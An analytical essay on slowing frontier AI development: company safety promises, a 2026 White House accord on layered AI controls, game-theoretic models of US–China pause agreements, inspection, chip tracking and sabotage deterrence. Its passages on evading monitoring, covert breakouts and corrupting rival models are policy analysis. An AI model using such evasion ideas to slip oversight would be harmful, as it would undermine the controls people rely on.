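The first results are more encouraging than Karpf's argument suggests, but they are a poor test of it. In early November METR published its finding that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The report came out two weeks before the share sale and embarrassed a chief executive who was calling for a slower pace. But investors may have welcomed the news, since faster research is part of what they were paying for. A finding that threatened a launch or the share price would be a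 better test of METR's independence.

Evaluators embedded in a company can show whether it has kept a promise, such as one to wait 14 days. Without them, outsiders would have to take the company's word for it. If the company has made no promise about speed, the evaluators can only report how fast it is moving.

### The White House accord

The American government's main response to the calls for pacing was another voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

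They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and should prevent models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
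3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

This is a standard way for large companies to manage risk. If OpenAI's executives did ignore internal warnings, a board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have acted on them. Also, when six competitors take on the same work, none of them loses much speed relative to the others.

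The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. A company could follow all four steps while doubling its computing power and releasing a new model every month. The accord sets no level of danger at which training must stop and no minimum time for testing. The outside auditor judges whether the controls work, not whether the company should build the model. A conscientious board might order a delay, but the accord doesn't require one.

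The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Both could support the accord because it left open whether a law would follow.

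The accord does little to help a rival judge whether American companies have slowed down. The auditors' reports go to each company's own board, so competitors and foreign governments may not see them. Trump also spent part of the day promising not to stifle the technology. Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

### Competition and other explanations

Companies also weaken promises for reasons other than pressure from rivals. In explaining its February revision, Anthropic also said that it had proved harder than expected to tell when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, and that governments hadn't introduced the regulation it had hoped its policy would encourage. The first would be a problem even for a company with no competitors, because a rule to stop at a threshold works badly if nobody can tell where the threshold is.

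Uncertainty about a threshold doesn't fully explain the change, because it could equally justify stopping earlier. Anthropic chose to promise less, and Kaplan explained this partly by what competitors were doing. Competition probably didn't create the measurement problem, but it influenced how the company responded to it.

An earlier revision is harder to classify. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude some threats from sophisticated insiders, about a week before it first applied that level. The company may have concluded that no commercial laboratory could meet the original standard. It may also have wanted to release Claude Opus 4 on schedule. The timing fits both explanations, and a company under less pressure could have delayed the release instead.

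OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework contains two changes with different causes. The clause about rivals explicitly depends on competition. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under the framework and said it would address it through other rules. Dropping persuasion may have been a mistake, but there is little sign that a competitor caused it.

If commercial pressure is the main cause, companies should first abandon the promises that most hurt their business and keep those that hurt it little. This is roughly what has happened. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training unilaterally but published more about its risks, and the White House accord calls for audits but not delays. If companies were instead learning from experience, the pattern should be less regular, since some lessons ought to lead to stricter rules and more delay.

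Anthropic's November delay doesn't fully fit that explanation, because the company slowed one of its most valuable projects nine months after dropping a promise that might have required it to. Its commercial success may have made the delay easier to accept, much as a longer lead allows more safety in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Fear of what its newest models could do may also have grown faster than the pressure to compete. Under either explanation, a rival would have little reason to count on another delay, because Anthropic can change its mind without breaking a promise.

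## What keeps a mutual slowdown from breaking down

Two governments that agreed to slow down together could hold each other to it, unlike a company that delays a model on its own, but each would still have a reason to cheat. In the second half of *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out when such an agreement could last. Under the agreement, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. The danger is a breakout, a secret advance by one of them. Whether the agreement holds depends on the response window, the time the other country has to act before the breakout becomes decisive.

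### What a mutual pause would gain

In Gan's scenario, a 12-month mutual pause lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%. The leader could lower it almost as much, to 29%, by pausing alone, because either way it gets a year of safety research before it restarts. But a mutual pause can last longer than the 12 months a lone leader can sustain, and a 24-month mutual pause lowers the risk to 7%.

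The 7% figure is based on the assumption that the first country to complete the transition ends the danger in both. If both programmes run to completion, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%. Most of the difference comes from the follower, which learns much more slowly. By Gan's formulas, two years of intensive safety research would cut the danger of the leader's later models to about a hundredth of what it would have been, but would cut the danger of the follower's models only to about a third. The two countries would therefore also have to agree on what happens after the restart, or bring the follower's safety research up to the leader's level during the pause.

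### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan gives each country a payoff of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling the future, and assumes that each gets half of that control unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, and the other payoffs follow in the same way:

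| Own payoff | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring, both countries race. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports these particular values, but they show how an agreement could work.

Suppose the countries pay for monitoring that detects a breakout at an average rate of *m* times a month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of detecting it in time is 1 − exp(−*mw*). The country that detects it gets 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. If it restarts, the cheater also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

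A country that expects this will comply if the chance of discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. Let *C*, *T* and *R* be the payoffs for mutual restraint, a successful breakout and a race. The monitoring has to satisfy

*m* ≥ (1/*w*) ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)],

which is 0.383/*w* with these payoffs. Monitoring also has a price, which Gan sets at 27*m* for each country. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint compared with a race. Cooperation is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains by cooperating. Here that requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. At the start of the pause the window is 12 months and the monitoring costs 0.86, so the agreement passes.

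A 32% chance of discovery still leaves a 68% chance that a breakout would succeed. The agreement holds because the gain from a successful breakout isn't worth the risk of discovery, but a government that is more willing to take risks, or more confident in its own secrecy, might try anyway. Reducing the chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost about 5.2, more than three times what each country gains.

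Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the countries still need some trust. At the minimum level of monitoring (*m* = 0.032), a country that is certain its rival will comply is indifferent between complying and cheating, so the slightest doubt leads it to race. At *m* = 0.05, a country does better by complying if it thinks its rival is more than 43% likely to comply. But that much monitoring uses up 1.35, nearly the whole gain.

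### Why the agreement gets weaker with time

A pause on capability research doesn't stop companies from installing chips. In Gan's scenario computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats late in the pause reaches the frozen leader sooner than one that cheats early:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of the monitoring needed | Each country's gain before that cost |
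|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, even though neither has cheated and the gap between their models has not changed. Inspection rules can go out of date in the same way. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a breakout are quick enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

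Several changes would move the date:

| Change | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes compliance more valuable. Gan assumes it lowers the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%. Cheating then becomes less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until the planned 36-month pause is nearly over. After month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up.

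A limit on new chips would address the cause directly. If computing power stopped growing during the pause, the catch-up time would stop falling. But AI companies use the same chips to serve customers, so such a limit would cost them much more than a halt to research alone.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is more than either country will pay for at Gan's basic price, though not at half that price. Parrack's estimates of Chinese computing power imply a catch-up time of about seven months. If those estimates are right, an agreement could barely start at the basic price.

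If the two countries are also equal in capability, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. An agreement can then hold only if a small lead is of little use. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a breakout becomes decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it can never start if six months' worth is enough.

Unequal prospects also make a mutual slowdown less stable. If the leader would expect 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, and the agreement fails at month 2.9.

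### How much fear an agreement needs

The risks in Gan's game are milder than those in the rest of the scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan puts the higher risks into the game, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than race. The game becomes Chicken, and no amount of monitoring can deter a follower that knows the leader won't restart. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing is safe enough to make the leader's threat to restart credible, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4.

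Too little danger also prevents an agreement. If the leader's full-speed programme has only a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they will pay very little for monitoring. A government that is very afraid of superintelligence is therefore more willing to pause but less able to threaten to restart, so convincing both governments of the danger may not be enough to sustain a slowdown.

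The game also depends on what a breakout achieves. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader. But even if the leader waits out the full 36 months, it completes the transition first, at month 39.6. Overtaking is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before then, perhaps for a cyberattack on the leader's data centres.

### When inspection exposes too much

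Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that such costs rarely prevent an agreement. They note that the world spent $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and that rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

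Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors who can go anywhere learn more than whether a state is cheating. They might find the weak points of a military base, or discover that the ammunition stores are empty. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

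Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. But the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so giving inspectors this access was too dangerous. Iraq blocked them mainly at these sites, and senior American officials took this as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

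The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Its later proposal gave inspectors access to only one missile production plant. As missiles left the plant, a sensor could identify banned ones without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership concluded that its generals were protecting themselves from embarrassment more than they were protecting military secrets.

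Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they study account for almost 40% of global military spending over two centuries. That makes the problem important, but it doesn't show that exposure decided every failed negotiation. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks cause trouble only because the rival refuses inspections intrusive enough to convince them it would be deterred from cheating.

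*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists model weights, algorithms and user data among the secrets that inspections of AI laboratories would have to protect. In most arms control, a leak helps a rival attack or defend against a weapon, but a leak of model weights gives the rival the weapon itself.

Adding this exposure to Gan's game would put a second limit on monitoring, which more money couldn't raise. Suppose a monitoring rate above 0.04 discoveries a month would expose too much. The response window would then have to be at least 9.6 months, so the agreement would fail at around month 8 instead of month 18.9. Making inspections cheaper would no longer help, so the extension to month 31.8 would be lost. To make the agreement last longer, inspections would have to reveal less for the same chance of discovery.

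Leaks would also shorten the window, because a follower could save what its inspectors had learned and use it in a breakout. In the simple version of Gan's model, stolen methods worth half of a six-month gap would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. More than a year of growth in computing power has a similar effect. Monitoring could therefore make a breakout both easier to detect and faster to carry out.

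Some verification designs reduce what inspections expose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres apart from military sites and ordinary data centres, so that inspectors see less unrelated activity. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

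AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's laboratories, with read-only access to internal messages, work logs and code. This needs no new technology, which is an advantage if a slowdown has to begin soon. But it is close to the most revealing arrangement possible, because inspectors could remember useful ideas they read, so it would suit two countries that feared the technology much more than they feared each other.

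### Declared and inspected computing power

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States makes good decisions about AI and other countries follow their own interests. In Gan's summary, Washington and Beijing agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), whose author wrote some of the plan, explains how the two governments would enforce the agreement without trusting each other.

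Under one plan for a mutual slowdown, the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and make. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, and by the plan's estimate they would find 98.5%. All these chips would go into licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. Companies would continue to train and sell models, but under a capability limit that the governments would raise together.

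A hidden project using the missing 1.5% of chips would progress slowly unless it could keep adding more. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's formulas give a similar answer. Suppose a country with the leader's computing power hid 1.5% of its chips and used them only for research. It would need about eight years to make the progress that an open programme makes in its first 12 months. A country with a ninth as much computing power would need about 25 years. If the first country could also double its hidden chips every six months, it would need less than three years. Controlling new chips therefore matters more than finding every existing one.

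The cost of verification also looks manageable. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that verification would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. These estimates support Coe and Vaynman's view that budgets are rarely the obstacle.

Plan A's greatest weakness is what could happen if the agreement collapses. *Additional research for Plan A* reports the researcher Tom Davidson's objection that the plan accumulates large amounts of computing power, or "dry tinder", that companies could quickly redirect to capability research. The same growth in computing power weakens Gan's agreement. Plan A's pause would last five years, while the longest-lasting agreement in Gan's main example survives for less than three. The plan would also make the rivals more alike, because both would work under the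 same limit and make their research transparent. If the pause failed after several years, the race that followed could be faster and closer than the one before it.

The plan proposes making the new computing power easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the chips in the other's data centres, or the countries could build in third states, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. An attack there would be less likely to start a world war. But a kill switch held by a rival is an extreme case of the exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe. A country that planned to break out of the agreement could begin by switching off the other's chips. Limiting the total number of chips, which *Additional research for Plan A* also discusses, seems better, though it would be more expensive for the companies.

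Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show that a country has broken a rule, but can't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as leaders and relative power change. Both would still have to trust the original declarations, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. Many of the necessary systems also don't exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology will probably take one or two years to develop.

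### Threats of sabotage

Unlike inspections, sabotage doesn't require a rival's permission. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state which saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how attacks might escalate from cyberattacks or secretly corrupting a model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories. If the threat worked, each country would restrain its own developers and nobody would have to attack.

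Such a threat could strengthen an agreement like Gan's. Suppose sabotage left a cheater with a payoff of 0 after discovery, instead of the 1.0 it would get from a race, and nothing else changed. A 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter a breakout. The shortest workable response window would fall from 6.89 to 4.4 months, and the agreement could last until about month 31.

But the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing, which is the main argument of AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that states have no clear line for when an attack would be justified. A training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better chatbot, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. States that rely on the threat of sabotage instead of inspections don't have to expose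 their work to a rival's inspectors, but they have to monitor each other with spies and satellites.

False alarms, which Gan's model leaves out, are also more dangerous when the response is an attack than when it is restarting research, which a government could stop again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance in any month that a rival is breaking out, and that intelligence agencies would notice 80% of breakouts but raise a false alarm in 5% of innocent months. Over 10,000 months, they would raise 80 true alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 14% of alarms would be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a country that had kept its word.

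Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see further weaknesses in this kind of deterrence. Key officials on each side must already believe that the threat is real, and some may not have heard about it. Better hardware and algorithms would probably make the deterrence temporary, as in Gan's model. The two researchers also think that it raises the risk of nuclear escalation, although they accept that an unrestrained race does too.

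Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned an AI lead into permanent dominance. On this view, states will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone recommends it, and governments can only try to make the threat of sabotage more stable. That is a good reason to agree in advance on what would count as a breakout and to keep data centres away from cities, but a much weaker reason to replace inspections with sabotage. The measures that would make the threat stable depend on the same information that inspections would provide.

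### Restraint in exchange for technology

Inspections and sabotage make cheating less attractive. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also offered states an incentive to comply. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an international AI agency that would similarly combine inspections with access to AI and a share of its benefits.

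In Gan's game, a gift from the leader to the follower can lengthen an agreement, but only if it is small. If the leader transfers 0.1 of its payoff for as long as both comply, the follower has more to lose by cheating, and the agreement lasts until about month 22 instead of month 18.9. If the leader transfers 0.3, the agreement can't even start, because the leader then has too little reason to comply. Benefits that the leader can share without giving up much are better. Access to medical discoveries might be one, since a cure is just as useful to Americans if Chinese patients have it too.

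The nuclear comparison is weakest on what the leader would share. Fuel for most power reactors isn't suitable for a bomb without further enrichment, which takes large and distinctive plants. But India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. AI may have no step like enrichment that separates the two. A model that can design drugs and write software may also help with weapons research and cyberattacks, and the methods used to build it are the ones a follower would need for a breakout.

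The leader could let other countries use its models while keeping the weights and methods to itself. Those countries would send questions to data centres that the leader controlled, and the leader could cut them off if they cheated. This may suit countries with no frontier developers of their own, and Plan A would bring them in by offering access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. China would be harder to persuade, because its government turned down Nvidia's H200 chips and would probably be even less willing to depend on models that Washington could switch off.
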